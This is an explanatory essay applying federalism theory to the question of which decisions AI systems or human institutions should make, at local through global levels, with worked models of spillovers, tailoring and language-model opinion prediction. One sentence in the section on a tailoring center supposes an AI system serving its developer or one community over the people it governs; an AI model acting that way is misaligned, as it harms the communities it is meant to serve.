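# Dividing decisions between AI systems and human institutions, from the local to the global level

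## What does it mean to give a decision to an AI system, and at what level?

Federalism divides the power to govern among several levels, such as towns, provinces and a national government, so that each has the last word on some subjects. Economists, lawyers and political philosophers use federalism theory to study which subjects belong at which level. For example, they study why a town might set its own parking rules while the national government runs the army, and why some matters might need an international body. The theory was developed on the assumption that people would make the decisions at every level. Governments now also use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, software that classifies, predicts, recommends or acts, usually after training on large amounts of data. In 2025, 41 US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, five times the number in 2023, according to Brookings'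 *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Dividing up decisions now also involves choosing whether a person, a human institution or an AI system should decide at a given level.

### The parts of a decision

A decision right is the recognized power to settle a given kind of question. A parent holds one over a child's bedtime, and a planning board holds one over whether a house may be built. Decision rights can be divided, so an AI system can be given only part of one. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides decision-making in organizations into four steps, which in plain words are proposing, approving, carrying out and reviewing. In the paper, reviewing covers both measuring decision-makers' performance and rewarding them for it.

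Fama and Jensen argued that large companies can survive without being owned by their managers because one group proposes and carries out decisions while another approves and reviews them. Managers know the business, and that knowledge is hard to pass on, so they should propose the plans. But shareholders take most of the gains and losses, so someone other than the managers, typically a board, has to approve the plans and check the results. A small firm can do without this separation because its owner does all of these jobs and bears the losses from mistakes.

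Fama and Jensen wrote about private organizations staffed by people, but their argument applies fairly directly to AI. An AI system bears none of the gains or losses from what it decides. The small firm's remedy, giving the decision maker a stake in the outcome, is not available because software that owns nothing cannot take one. Its vendor could, but that is a different arrangement. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, someone else should approve and review the decisions that an AI system proposes and carries out.

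Deployed AI systems take over different parts of a decision. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) describes software in Seattle that checks building plans for completeness and compliance with local codes before a human inspector sees them. The inspector still decides whether to approve them. In Los Angeles County, a predictive model identifies households at high risk of losing their homes, and agencies then contact them to offer help. New York State's labor department goes considerably further, and much of what its system does can fairly be called deciding. It scores unemployment claims for fraud risk and suspends or denies payments, often with no human input at the early stages, and people review the cases it flags.

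### Formal and real authority

Even a careful formal division of decisions can be misleading about who controls them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate can each spend effort finding out which of several projects is worth doing. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves his suggestion because choosing without information could be worse, so he has real authority without formal authority.

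Suppose an official in a benefits office receives 200 applications a day and has time to study ten. On the rest, she signs whatever a system recommends. Let *E* be the chance that she knows enough about a given file to judge it herself, here 0.05, and *e* the chance that the system has a usable recommendation, say 0.9. Her own judgment settles 5% of the files. The system's recommendation settles (1 − *E*) × *e* = 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, though she signs those decisions too. The other 9.5% wait because she doesn't know enough to judge them and the system has no usable recommendation.

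The model also shows why she might reasonably carry on like this. Let *B* be the value to her office of the best decision on a file, and let *α* be the share of that value the office gets, on average, when the system's choice goes through. For a human subordinate, *α* falls below 1 because his interests differ from his superior's. For an AI system the gap might come from a target its developers set that does not quite match what the office wants. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, the expected value of a file is

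*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*.

With *α* at 0.8 this comes to 0.734*B*. The gain from studying one more file herself is (1 − *eα*) × *B*, or 0.28*B*. If the system improves so that *e* is 0.99 and *α* is 0.95, that gain drops to about 0.06*B*, and an official with other work to do will study fewer files. Real authority then gradually shifts to the system without any change in the rules.

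Aghion and Tirole name several conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including an overloaded superior and urgent decisions. Software that handles many cases quickly tends to create both. Their main reasons for giving a subordinate *formal* authority apply less well to software. A person whom nobody can overrule has more reason to gather information and may be more willing to take the job, but a program does not work less thoroughly because a supervisor might reverse its decisions. The case for giving an AI system formal authority would have to rest on something else, such as the cost or delay of human review.

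US federal rules already have to draw this distinction. They require extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. The Biden administration's earlier test also covered systems that "significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, including tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden-era policy, argues in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that this "can be really hard to tell", because such systems usually inform a human. The same difficulty arises in the benefits office, where an agency could truthfully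 report that an official makes every decision.

Albania is roughly the reverse case, in which an AI system has a grand title but uncertain power. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a system called Diella as a "minister" in charge of all public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) records that he promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". But a decree gave the prime minister direct responsibility, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports that Rama, presenting a new model of centralized procurement, also said technology would support every link in the process while people would still make the decisions. On that account, formal authority remains with people. The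 software's real authority depends on how often officials depart from its output.

### Two questions, one grid

People arguing about AI in government often confuse the level at which a decision is made with whether a human or an AI makes it. Someone who fears a remote, uniform AI bureaucracy may be objecting to its remoteness, in which case a remote human ministry should worry them too. They may instead be objecting to AI making the decisions, in which case they should also object to an AI doing so at the town hall.

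A decision's level is the range of people it binds: one person, an organization, a locality, a nation or the world. Federations also have a state or provincial level between locality and nation. Each decision can be classified by its level and by whether an AI system or a human institution makes it.

| Level | A person or human institution decides | An AI system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A worker chooses between two job offers | A phone's filter sends a message to the spam folder |
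| Organization | A hospital board sets next year's budget | A bank's software blocks a suspicious card payment |
| Locality | A Seattle inspector approves a building plan | Software in Chattanooga adjusts the traffic lights |
| State or province | A legislature sets the rate of unemployment benefit | New York's system suspends an unemployment claim |
| Nation | A parliament votes on the defense budget | Face matching at the US border verifies a traveler's identity |
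| World | The UN Security Council imposes sanctions that bind every member state | None so far |

The border entry counts as a national decision even though each match concerns one traveler. This is because a single system applies a single national rule to every traveler, and people step in mainly when it errs or a traveler appeals.

Traffic control in Chattanooga involves two kinds of decision. Software times the signals and gives priority to buses and emergency vehicles, but whether to favor speed, safety or lower emissions is a political choice, as Dedyaev points out. People can choose the aim and let the software handle individual cases.

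A central AI authority with worldwide reach would fill the empty cell. This means an AI system with binding power over many communities on at least one subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known term, the singleton, means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be an AI system or a human world government.

Real authority can also move from one level to another. None of the cities in Dedyaev's sample develops its complex AI systems entirely in-house, and most buy ready-made products or work with outside partners. If a hundred cities bought the same permit-checking software and left its default settings alone, each would keep its formal authority, but the vendor's defaults would settle the same question for all of them. The grid would class this as a local decision, although in practice it looks more like a national one.

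### Federalism, subsidiarity and four tests

In a federation, unlike a unitary state, at least two levels of government each have final authority over something, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003). A local office that only carries out national orders does not make a country federal. Da Silva (2023), in *Federalism as an institutional doctrine*, reduces the subject to the question of "who can decide what when".

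Subsidiarity, as Follesdal defines it in *Subsidiarity*, is a rebuttable presumption in favor of the more local unit. Anyone who wants to move a power upward must show that the more central body would achieve certain objectives more efficiently or effectively. The European Union did much to popularize the word, but the idea is far older. The Confucian philosopher Mencius held that a person in need should look first to the family, then to the community, and only then to the ruler.

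Follesdal acknowledges that the principle gives definite answers only once people have agreed on the objectives, so two courts can both invoke it and still disagree if one exists to protect market freedoms and the other to protect human rights. As it stands, the principle also doesn't help us choose between a human and a machine, since a town's software is as local as its clerk. A similar presumption in favor of human decision-makers would need its own argument.

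Four tests do most of the work of upholding or rebutting the presumption:

- Spillovers: when one community's decision helps or harms people outside it, as when a town fouls a river that its neighbors drink from, a larger body has a stronger claim to decide.
- Preference heterogeneity: the more communities differ in what they want from the same policy, the more a single policy for all of them will disappoint.
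- Information: a decision should go to whoever has the relevant knowledge or can get it cheaply.
- Accountability: the people who live with a decision should be able to find out who made it and to correct or replace that decider.

The first two are central to the decentralization theorem, the best-known formal result in the field. Theorists devised all four for choosing a level, but each is also somewhat relevant to choosing a decider. For instance, an AI system may lack local knowledge, or nobody may be accountable for its errors.

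### AI at three levels of US government

Dedyaev studied how US governments use AI in practice by comparing thirty deployments, ten each from federal, state and municipal government, and sorting them by purpose. Control-oriented systems detect violations, monitor behavior, impose sanctions or restrict access to services. Support-oriented systems widen access, cut paperwork, help to prevent harm or inform decisions that carry no direct penalty. Dedyaev concludes that federal AI is used mainly for control, that state AI combines the two purposes, and that municipal AI is used mainly for support and rarely makes binding decisions.

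The classifications in Dedyaev's own case tables give a softer picture:

| Level | Control | Support | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| State | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Municipal | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Five control systems and four support systems are weak evidence that federal AI is control-oriented. One of the five is the Postal Service's system for sorting mail and finding lost parcels, and if it were counted as support, federal support systems would outnumber control systems five to four. Even if Dedyaev had drawn the cases at random, a gap between federal and municipal control systems at least as wide as five to two would occur by chance about one time in three.

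Dedyaev did not choose the cases at random and gives no criteria for choosing them. The stated aim is "analytic rather than statistical generalization", which means looking for mechanisms without making claims about proportions. The state list is the weakest. It includes a Colorado statute and a Texas one, which regulate AI rather than deploy it, and a downtown authority's facial-recognition cameras. It also includes two county homelessness programs, although a county prosecutor's office is on the municipal list. If the three local bodies are moved to the municipal list, where they seem to belong, the municipal finding still holds up reasonably well, with ten support systems out of thirteen. But only five state deployments remain, too few to characterize AI use at that level.

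The official inventory offers some evidence against the claim that the federal government uses AI mostly for control. Brookings found that law enforcement accounts for 54% of the AI uses at the Department of Justice and 36% at Homeland Security, but 45% of those at Veterans Affairs concern health, and 52% of those at the Social Security Administration concern services and benefits. Across the government, the most common category is science, according to FedScoop, partly because NASA began reporting research uses and went from 18 entries to 425. However, the inventory omits the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. It also gives every entry the same weight, so the border system, which has processed more than 540 million travelers, counts as much as a chatbot that drafts memos would.

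Any remaining pattern may simply reflect the different jobs that each level of government does. The federal government guards borders and collects income tax, while cities issue permits and repair sewers. Dedyaev rejects this explanation, arguing that similar policy areas show different uses of AI at different levels. But the sample contains few close matches, and the closest is evidence against that argument. Tax-fraud detection at the Internal Revenue Service, benefit-fraud detection in New York and building-code enforcement in Stockton all count as control, at three different levels. On this evidence, the way each level uses AI seems to depend on the job it already had.

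## How does federalism theory decide which level should choose?

Economists call the question of which level of government should do which job the assignment problem. They usually compare two kinds of loss. Towns that decide alone tend to ignore how their decisions affect their neighbors, while a national government tends to give every town the same thing, even when some want something else.

### Spillovers and uniformity

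The economist Wallace Oates built much of the modern theory around this trade-off in a 1972 book. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 2002) gives the resulting practical rule that a public service should belong to the lowest level of government whose territory includes both its benefits and its costs. A town would provide street lighting, while the national government would provide defense, which protects the whole country at once.

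The rule rests on the decentralization theorem, which applies to a service that people use only in their own area and that costs the same whichever government provides it. If each local government supplies the amount that is best for its own residents, the result is at least as efficient as any single amount that a central government could supply everywhere. This is because every local government could choose the uniform amount, so choosing the best amount for its residents can't leave them worse off than the uniform amount would.

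The theorem assumes there are no spillovers or economies of scale, and it compares local choice only with a center that treats every place alike. A center that varied its policy by district might do better, but Oates doubts that real central governments can do this much. A central agency has trouble finding out what people want in each locality. Even if it knew, pressure from voters and politicians for equal treatment would make it hard to give one area more than another. The gains from local choice also depend on how widely demand and costs vary between places, and on how strongly demand responds to price.

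Oates assigns steadying the economy and helping the poor mainly to central government. A town that cuts taxes in a slump will see most of the extra money spent on goods made elsewhere. A town that taxes its rich residents heavily to support its poor ones risks losing rich residents and attracting more poor ones. Oates cites a study by Jonah Gelbach which found that US states paid less in welfare because recipients moved in response to benefit levels. Both arguments are about spillovers, in this case of money and people crossing borders. Oates calls all of this guidance rather than principle, partly because a service that one country treats as local may be provincial or national in another.

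### Moving to a preferred community

The theorem assumes that local governments know what their residents want. Even in a small town this is hard to learn, because people have a reason to understate how much they value a shared service if they can use it while others pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, suggested that people reveal their preferences by moving. A family with children might choose a suburb that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer might choose one with a municipal course. With enough communities to choose from, people would sort themselves into places that suit them, much as shoppers choose among goods.

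The model rests on seven assumptions, some of them strong. People move freely, know what each community offers and have many to choose from. They live on dividends, so they don't have to live near a job. Services do not spill over from one community to another. Each community has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident, and it recruits or discourages newcomers to reach that size. Tiebout's example is a beach town whose 13,000 residents need 500 yards of sand. If the beach is 600 yards long, the town can't double in size, and anyone else who wants that way of life has to find a similar town or accept a less suitable one.

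Tiebout also worked through a version with no such limits, in which everyone gets exactly the services they want. In that version there could be as many communities as people, with each person as their own municipal government, and he did not consider it even a first approximation to reality. He conceded that moving is costly, and that where spillovers between communities are large enough, "some form of integration may be indicated". For example, inadequate policing in one town hurts the next town, which is part of why there are state police and an FBI.

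In their survey *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) describe models by later theorists in which people move freely and vote on local spending, yet still end up in mixed communities of the wrong size. Economists can restore the efficient result by adding competing developers who build whole communities and charge an entry fee, but Agrawal and his coauthors call this setup generally unrealistic.

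The evidence on whether people sort in this way is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues report three studies in its favor:

- Eberts and Gronberg (1981) found that in metropolitan areas with more school districts, incomes vary less within each district.
- Banzhaf and Walsh (2008) found that people moved into areas where toxic industrial pollution had fallen.
- Epple and Sieg (1999) tested whether the pattern of where people live fits the conditions that sorting implies, and found that it does.

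Rhode and Strumpf's 2003 study of long-run trends conflicts with these findings. If people sort by what they want from government, communities should grow more different in their taxes, spending and populations, but Rhode and Strumpf found that they had grown more alike. Other forces could be hiding the sorting, since employers need many kinds of workers nearby, and those workers won't all want the same services.

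On balance, these studies support a weaker claim than Tiebout's. People respond to what places offer, at least when it is as noticeable as pollution, but none of the four studies shows that moving leads communities to provide the right amount of anything. Eberts and Gronberg measured income, which is only a rough stand-in for what people want from a school. Boadway and Tremblay (2010) go further, calling Tiebout's model "far from compelling" both as a description of federations and as a guide to designing them.

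Local choice can still work when nobody moves, as long as local governments pay attention to residents. The survey has more direct evidence on this. After Bolivia gave localities larger grants and more control over them, investment shifted toward what each place needed. When Norway let municipalities decide how to divide a fixed grant among services, their spending began to follow local demand. But local control can also let the most powerful local people take over a service. In Pakistan, giving irrigation systems to farmers' organizations went along with more theft of water and a more unequal distribution that favored large landowners. In Malawi, however, village chiefs targeted subsidies more efficiently than a centralized scheme did.

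Oates found little evidence for a further worry, that communities competing for business will cut taxes and standards until services suffer. When the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the states in the 1980s, the few studies that looked for a decline in pollution control found none. Oates also cites simulations by Ian Parry in which the typical loss from tax competition was about three cents per dollar of revenue. This literature is small, and most of it concerns one country.

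### The two-district example

Whether spillovers outweigh differences in taste depends on how large each is, and a small model makes the comparison exact. It comes from the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, whose 2003 work Agrawal and colleagues use to explain the trade-off. Two districts have equal populations, and everyone has the same income, *y*. Each district has a public service, say parks, which costs every resident *p* in tax per unit. A resident's utility, a number for how well off she is, equals

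(1 − *m*) ln *x* + *m*[(1 − *κ*) ln *g* + *κ* ln *h*].

Here *x* is what she has left for herself after tax, *g* is the level of parks in her own district, and *h* is the level next door. The weight *m* measures how much she cares about parks compared with private spending. The parameter *κ* (kappa) measures spillovers. When *κ* is 0, she cares only about her own district's parks, and when it is 0.5, the highest value in the model, she cares equally about both districts' parks. The logarithms (ln) build in diminishing returns, because each doubling of the parks adds the same amount to her utility.

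A district that decides alone can't control its neighbor's parks, so it takes *h* as given. Buying *g* units leaves each resident with *y* − *pg*. The district therefore chooses *g* to maximize (1 − *m*) ln(*y* − *pg*) + *m*(1 − *κ*) ln *g*. It should keep buying until the cost of one more unit in lost private spending, (1 − *m*)*p*/(*y* − *pg*), equals the benefit to its own residents, *m*(1 − *κ*)/*g*. Solving for *g* gives local spending:

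*g* = *m*(1 − *κ*)*y* / ((1 − *m**κ*)*p*).

This falls as *κ* rises. A district buys fewer parks when more of their benefit goes to people next door, who have no say in its budget.

A uniform center has to set *g* and *h* at the same level. The two terms in the square brackets then add up to ln *g* whatever *κ* is, since any benefit that leaves one district arrives in the other and the center counts both. It maximizes the two districts' combined utility, (2 − *m*₁ − *m*₂) ln(*y* − *pg*) + (*m*₁ + *m*₂) ln *g*, and chooses

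*g* = (*m*₁ + *m*₂)*y* / (2*p*).

Now suppose *y* and *p* are both 1, and district 1 cares little about parks (*m*₁ = 0.1) while district 2 cares more (*m*₂ = 0.3). Without spillovers, district 1 would choose 0.1 for itself and district 2 would choose 0.3, but the center gives each district 0.2.

| Spillovers (*κ*) | District 1 buys | District 2 buys | Total welfare, local choice | Total welfare, uniform center |
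|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | −0.936 | −1.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.255 | −0.989 | −1.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.063 | 0.205 | −1.066 | −1.001 |

The welfare totals are negative only because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, and the higher total is still better. Raising everyone's income by 1% adds about 0.02 to the total, so local choice's lead of 0.065 with no spillovers is worth about 3.3% of everyone's income. At *κ* = 0.2 the lead falls to roughly 0.6% of income. The two arrangements tie near *κ* = 0.24, and by *κ* = 0.4 the center leads by about as much as local choice did with no spillovers. The center's total stayed the same, but local choice got worse because the two districts together bought 0.27 units of parks instead of 0.40.

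The totals don't show the disagreement between the districts. District 2 is already better off under central choice once *κ* passes about 0.08. District 1 does better under local choice at every value of *κ*, since it can keep its own taxes low and enjoy its neighbor's larger parks. At *κ* = 0.4, central choice would raise district 2's welfare by 0.140 and lower district 1's by 0.074. The total would rise, but district 1 would have good reason to vote no unless district 2 offered it something in return. Oates's approach ranks the two arrangements by total welfare, and someone who gives more weight to consent, or to the worse-off district, might rank them differently.

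The level of spillovers at which the two arrangements tie depends on how much the districts' preferences differ. If both districts had *m* = 0.2, the arrangements would tie with no spillovers, and central choice would do better with any at all. With weights of 0.15 and 0.25, they tie at about 0.18. A wider gap does not keep raising that point, which stays at about 0.24 with weights of 0.05 and 0.35. In that case, local choice starts with a much bigger lead but loses it faster as spillovers increase, because district 2 cares a lot about parks and its neighbor builds almost none.

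Economies of scale, like spillovers, can favor central provision. If the center could supply parks about 15% more cheaply than the districts, that saving alone would cancel the advantage of local choice at *κ* = 0. The example also assumes that the center seeks the best combined result for the two districts, which a center captured by one district would not do.

Nobody can observe *κ* directly in a real policy, but the COVID-19 pandemic gives some idea of what estimating it involves. A county that closed its businesses bore the economic cost itself, while its neighbors got part of the benefit through fewer infections. Closures could also harm neighbors if people went to the next county to do what their own had banned. Agrawal and colleagues cite work on US counties which found that the benefit to neighbors was larger than the harm, so counties acting alone would do too little. By another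 estimate, the federal government could have prevented more than two-thirds of US deaths in the first wave by copying the earliest and strictest states. That estimate leaves out the cost of the closures, and both the cost and the spread of the disease varied by region. Studies that included these costs and regional differences tended to favor central decisions tailored to each region, an option that the two-district example rules out by assumption.

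### When spillovers favor local choice

Stronger spillovers always help the center's case in the two-district example, but Koethenbuerger (2007) showed in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* that this is not true in general. His model also has two regions and a center that sets uniform spending, but each region benefits from its own public spending plus a fraction *α* of its neighbor's. A rise in *α* therefore makes every unit of spending more useful, whereas a rise in *κ* only shifts a resident's concern from her own parks to the parks next door.

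When *α* rises slightly, welfare grows faster under whichever arrangement spends more. That may be local choice, even though regions deciding alone spend too little on things that benefit their neighbors. If demand is elastic, a region that values the service twice as highly wants more than twice as much of it, so a region with strong demand may spend enough on its own to push total spending above what the center would choose.

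Suppose two regions value the service at 2 and 7, as in one of Koethenbuerger's illustrations, and each wants an amount equal to the square of its value. Without spillovers, they buy 4 and 49 units, or 53 in all. A center that must buy the same amount for every region uses the average value, 4.5, and buys 20.25 units for each, or 40.5 in all. Leaving income aside, total welfare in this case happens to equal the total number of units bought, so local choice leads by 12.5. If spillovers rise to *α* = 0.05, welfare grows to about 55.5 under local choice and 42.5 under the center, which widens the local lead to 13.

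The result holds only when demand is elastic and spillovers are fairly weak, and it disappears with the logarithmic utility of the two-district example. More importantly, Koethenbuerger proved that, in his model, extra spillovers can increase the advantage of local choice only where local choice is already better. They never make local choice better where central choice was better before, so Oates's basic conclusion stands. But the result does undermine the common argument that growing spillovers must strengthen the case for centralizing.

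### What subsidiarity leaves open

The economic model takes two districts as given and covers only whether they or the center should choose. Real disputes often have more claimants. In *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, Da Silva argues that subsidiarity, the presumption in favor of the most local unit able to decide, gives too little guidance on its own. Da Silva first separates two questions that scholars often conflate: which bodies are fit to hold some power, and which of them should hold a particular power. A province and a city may each have a distinct culture that deserves protection. That could entitle both to some authority, but it doesn't determine which should set language policy. Subsidiarity is one of the few principles aimed at the second question, but it can't answer it without a way to identify the right unit.

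Some versions of subsidiarity give a decision to the people most affected by it, but Da Silva's examples suggest that those people can be hard to identify. If a province runs a park inside a city and most of the park's users live in the suburbs, it is unclear who is most affected when the park closes during an epidemic. Commuters might deserve more say over city roads because they drive on them every day, or less because they pay no property tax there. The "closest" level of government is no easier to define. Taken literally, the term would favor cities over provinces almost everywhere, yet most federations give their cities no constitutional powers.

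Da Silva thinks the appeal to local knowledge holds up best, but mainly for single decisions. A city may know where to put virus-testing sites this month, but it doesn't follow that the city should run public health policy, or even that it will know best where the sites should go next year. This seems right, and it limits the information test, because constitutions assign whole subjects for decades, while the knowledge that would justify the choice is often about one case.

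Da Silva argues that when subsidiarity gives a sensible answer, that answer actually rests on some underlying interest, such as democratic control, local knowledge or the protection of a culture. Agrawal and colleagues reach a similar view from economics, describing subsidiarity as mainly a legal and political idea that may not clearly assign powers on economic criteria. Defenders of subsidiarity can reply that it is still useful as a presumption because it determines who has to make the case. That is a fair point when a town faces a national government, but the presumption helps much less when two local bodies both claim the power, or when it is so easily overridden that it rarely changes the result.

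Canada's dispute over carbon pricing is Da Silva's main example of the presumption in favor of local control giving way. Everyone involved agreed that the provinces could set their own emissions standards, and several had chosen not to. Alberta's Court of Appeal invoked subsidiarity against the federal law, but in 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law without engaging with that argument. Da Silva concludes that any such presumption must be very weak, and doubts that it exists. A supporter of subsidiarity could answer that the presumption gave way for a good reason, since carbon emissions cross every provincial border. But that reason is a spillover, and a judge can assess spillovers without any view on whether local government is better. The Supreme Court's test depended only on whether one province's refusal to cooperate would stop the others from dealing with the problem, and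 whether its failure to act would do grave harm outside its borders.

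## Could one AI system serve communities that want different things?

The case for local choice in the two-district example assumes that a central government must give both districts the same parks. Besley and Coate themselves objected to that assumption, because real central governments build more roads and parks in some places than in others. A planner who could vary what each district gets could respect local tastes and still count the benefits that cross the border. Besley and Coate thought the real case for local choice was political, because a legislature of district representatives may not behave like that planner.

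### A center that tailors its policy

Keep the earlier numbers, with income and the price of parks both at 1 and preference weights of 0.1 in district 1 and 0.3 in district 2. The center can now set parks and taxes separately for each district, as long as the taxes cover the total cost. To choose the parks in district 1, it adds their value to the residents there to their value to the neighbors:

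*g*₁ = [*m*₁(1 − *κ*) + *m*₂*κ*] × *y*/*p*.

The formula for district 2 is the same with the districts swapped. Each resident pays *m* × *y* in tax, which is always 0.10 in district 1 and 0.30 in district 2.

| Spillovers (*κ*) | Parks in district 1 | Parks in district 2 | Welfare, tailoring center | Welfare, local choice | Welfare, uniform center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.936 | −0.936 | −1.001 |
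| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.26 | −0.970 | −0.989 | −1.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.986 | −1.066 | −1.001 |

Without spillovers, the tailoring center does exactly what the districts would do on their own. With spillovers, it does better than both earlier arrangements, and at *κ* = 0.4 its advantage over local choice is worth about 4% of everyone's income. It also eases the conflict between the districts. At *κ* = 0.4, the uniform center left district 1 worse off than local choice did, but the tailoring center improves on local choice by 0.030 in district 1 and 0.051 in district 2. At *κ* = 0.2, district 2 is slightly worse off than under local choice because it pays for some of its neighbor's parks. A different split of the taxes could fix that.

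Much of the gain comes from varying the taxes. If the center tailors the parks but charges everyone the same, total welfare at *κ* = 0.4 is −0.999, hardly better than under the uniform center.

AI could help with one obstacle Oates saw to such tailoring, the difficulty of finding out what each place wants. A single system could in principle read the survey answers, complaints and budgets of a thousand towns and draft a separate plan for each, which no ministry has the staff to do. If the plans were good, the classic drawback of centralization would disappear. AI would do much less to reduce the pressure for equal treatment. Residents of district 2 pay three times as much tax as people with the same income next door, and voters or courts might reject that however good the reasons were.

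The result also assumes that the center knows what each district wants, that the districts report it honestly, and that the center aims at their combined welfare.

Districts may not report their preferences honestly when their taxes depend on those reports. Suppose *κ* is 0.4 and district 2 claims a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.3. Its tax falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and both districts get fewer parks. District 2's residents end up 0.006 better off, while those in district 1 lose 0.028. Total welfare drops to −1.008, below its level under the uniform center with honest reports. Charging everyone the same tax doesn't solve this, because district 2 then gains by exaggerating its weight.

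The center's aim matters even more. Suppose *κ* is 0.2 and district 2 controls a center that taxes everyone equally. District 2 would build 0.48 units of parks at home and 0.12 next door, which gives a total of −1.058, well below the total under local choice. An AI system that served its developer, or whichever community gave it instructions, could do similar damage.

### How well do language models know what people want?

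A system that could predict communities' preferences accurately would rely less on what they chose to report. The best evidence on whether AI can do this comes from studies of language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers ask a model how people in some country or group would answer a survey question, then compare its answer with the answers people actually gave.

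Some of the results are good. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested four models against a survey in 125 countries that asked people how many of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Given only a country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku missed the average answer by 7.6 percentage points. The error fell to about 5 points when the model was also given the share of people who said they would contribute themselves, and with fuller data it did about as well as ordinary regressions. But adding that share made GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash less accurate. All four models did worse in poorer and less connected countries.

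Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, found a similar gap between rich and poor countries. They tested nine older open models on 160 questions and 59 countries from the World Values Survey, which compares people's values across countries. More than 95% of Iraqis in the survey trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but one model predicted around 40% for both. When asked to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security. Asked in English about Jordanians, Qwen2.5-72B put all its probability on freedom, but asked in Arabic it put 79% on security, and a planner with that inconsistency would not be much use to Jordan.

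The wording of the request matters in newer models too. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions, for 13 combinations of language and country. It scored how far the models' answers were from people's real answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's default answers scored 0.343. Telling it the user's country reduced the distance only to 0.336, and asking it to answer as someone from that country reduced it to 0.313. Asking it to forecast what such a person would say reduced it the most, to 0.270. These distances can't reach zero, because the study compares a single answer with a whole population's spread of answers. Still, the models had more trouble with questions about democracy and trust in institutions, which a governing system would need to get right.

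Asking a model for the whole spread of a group's answers can help. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tried this with GPT-4o-mini on 84 US policy questions and 20 demographic groups. Asking directly for the spread was more accurate than 20 rounds of role-play in 77% of the 1,680 cases. The role-play made each group look far more uniform than it is.

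Exaggerated differences between groups may be the most serious problem for tailoring. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with surveys covering the United States and 63 countries. On the international questions, every model predicted individuals' answers 11 to 22 percentage points less accurately than the best simple method based on real respondents' demographics. The models also inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold. Americans' politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but in the models' answers it explained up to 67%. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

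The two-district example gives an idea of how much harm such an error could do. Suppose the center believes the gap between the districts is twice its true size and takes their weights to be 0 and 0.4. At *κ* = 0.4, its tailored plan scores −1.001, the same as giving both districts identical parks, so the exaggeration cancels the whole benefit of tailoring. This is only a rough guide, because gaps in survey answers are not the same as preference weights.

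According to *The Culture Within* (2026), countries that models represent as similar also tend to give similar survey answers. Across 43 countries, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.54, depending on the model and the method, compared with 0.25 for physical distance alone. But a model built in a country isn't necessarily more accurate about it. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found that China's DeepSeek had no distinct advantage in simulating Chinese opinion.

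Newer models may well do better than these. For now, the most reliable improvement has come from giving the models real survey data. When Jian and colleagues supplied a group's answers to related questions, the variation in one model's accuracy between countries fell by almost half. So a tailoring center would still have to ask people what they want, which brings back the problem of honesty. People have little reason to lie in an anonymous survey, but they might lie if their answers determined their taxes.

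### What a shared system loses

Even a central authority that knew everyone's preferences could lose the policy experiments that separate governments make possible. In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory, trying out a policy without risk to the rest of the country. Economists call this laboratory federalism. For example, Massachusetts passed a health insurance law in 2006 that became a model for the national law of 2010.

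Suppose ten states each try a different approach to some problem, and each approach independently has a 20% chance of working well. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and the other states can then copy it. A central authority that picks one approach for everyone has only a 40% chance of success, even if it is twice as good at picking.

A sensible center would also run ten trials, and might run them better by choosing the sites at random and sharing the costs. States left alone probably experiment too little, since each bears the losses from its own failures while the others can copy its successes. But a center's own ideas limit the range of its trials. A system that tailors policy varies it where it predicts that preferences or conditions differ, and has little reason to test an option that it predicts will do badly everywhere. Independent communities do try such options,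 sometimes for poor reasons, and occasionally the options work.

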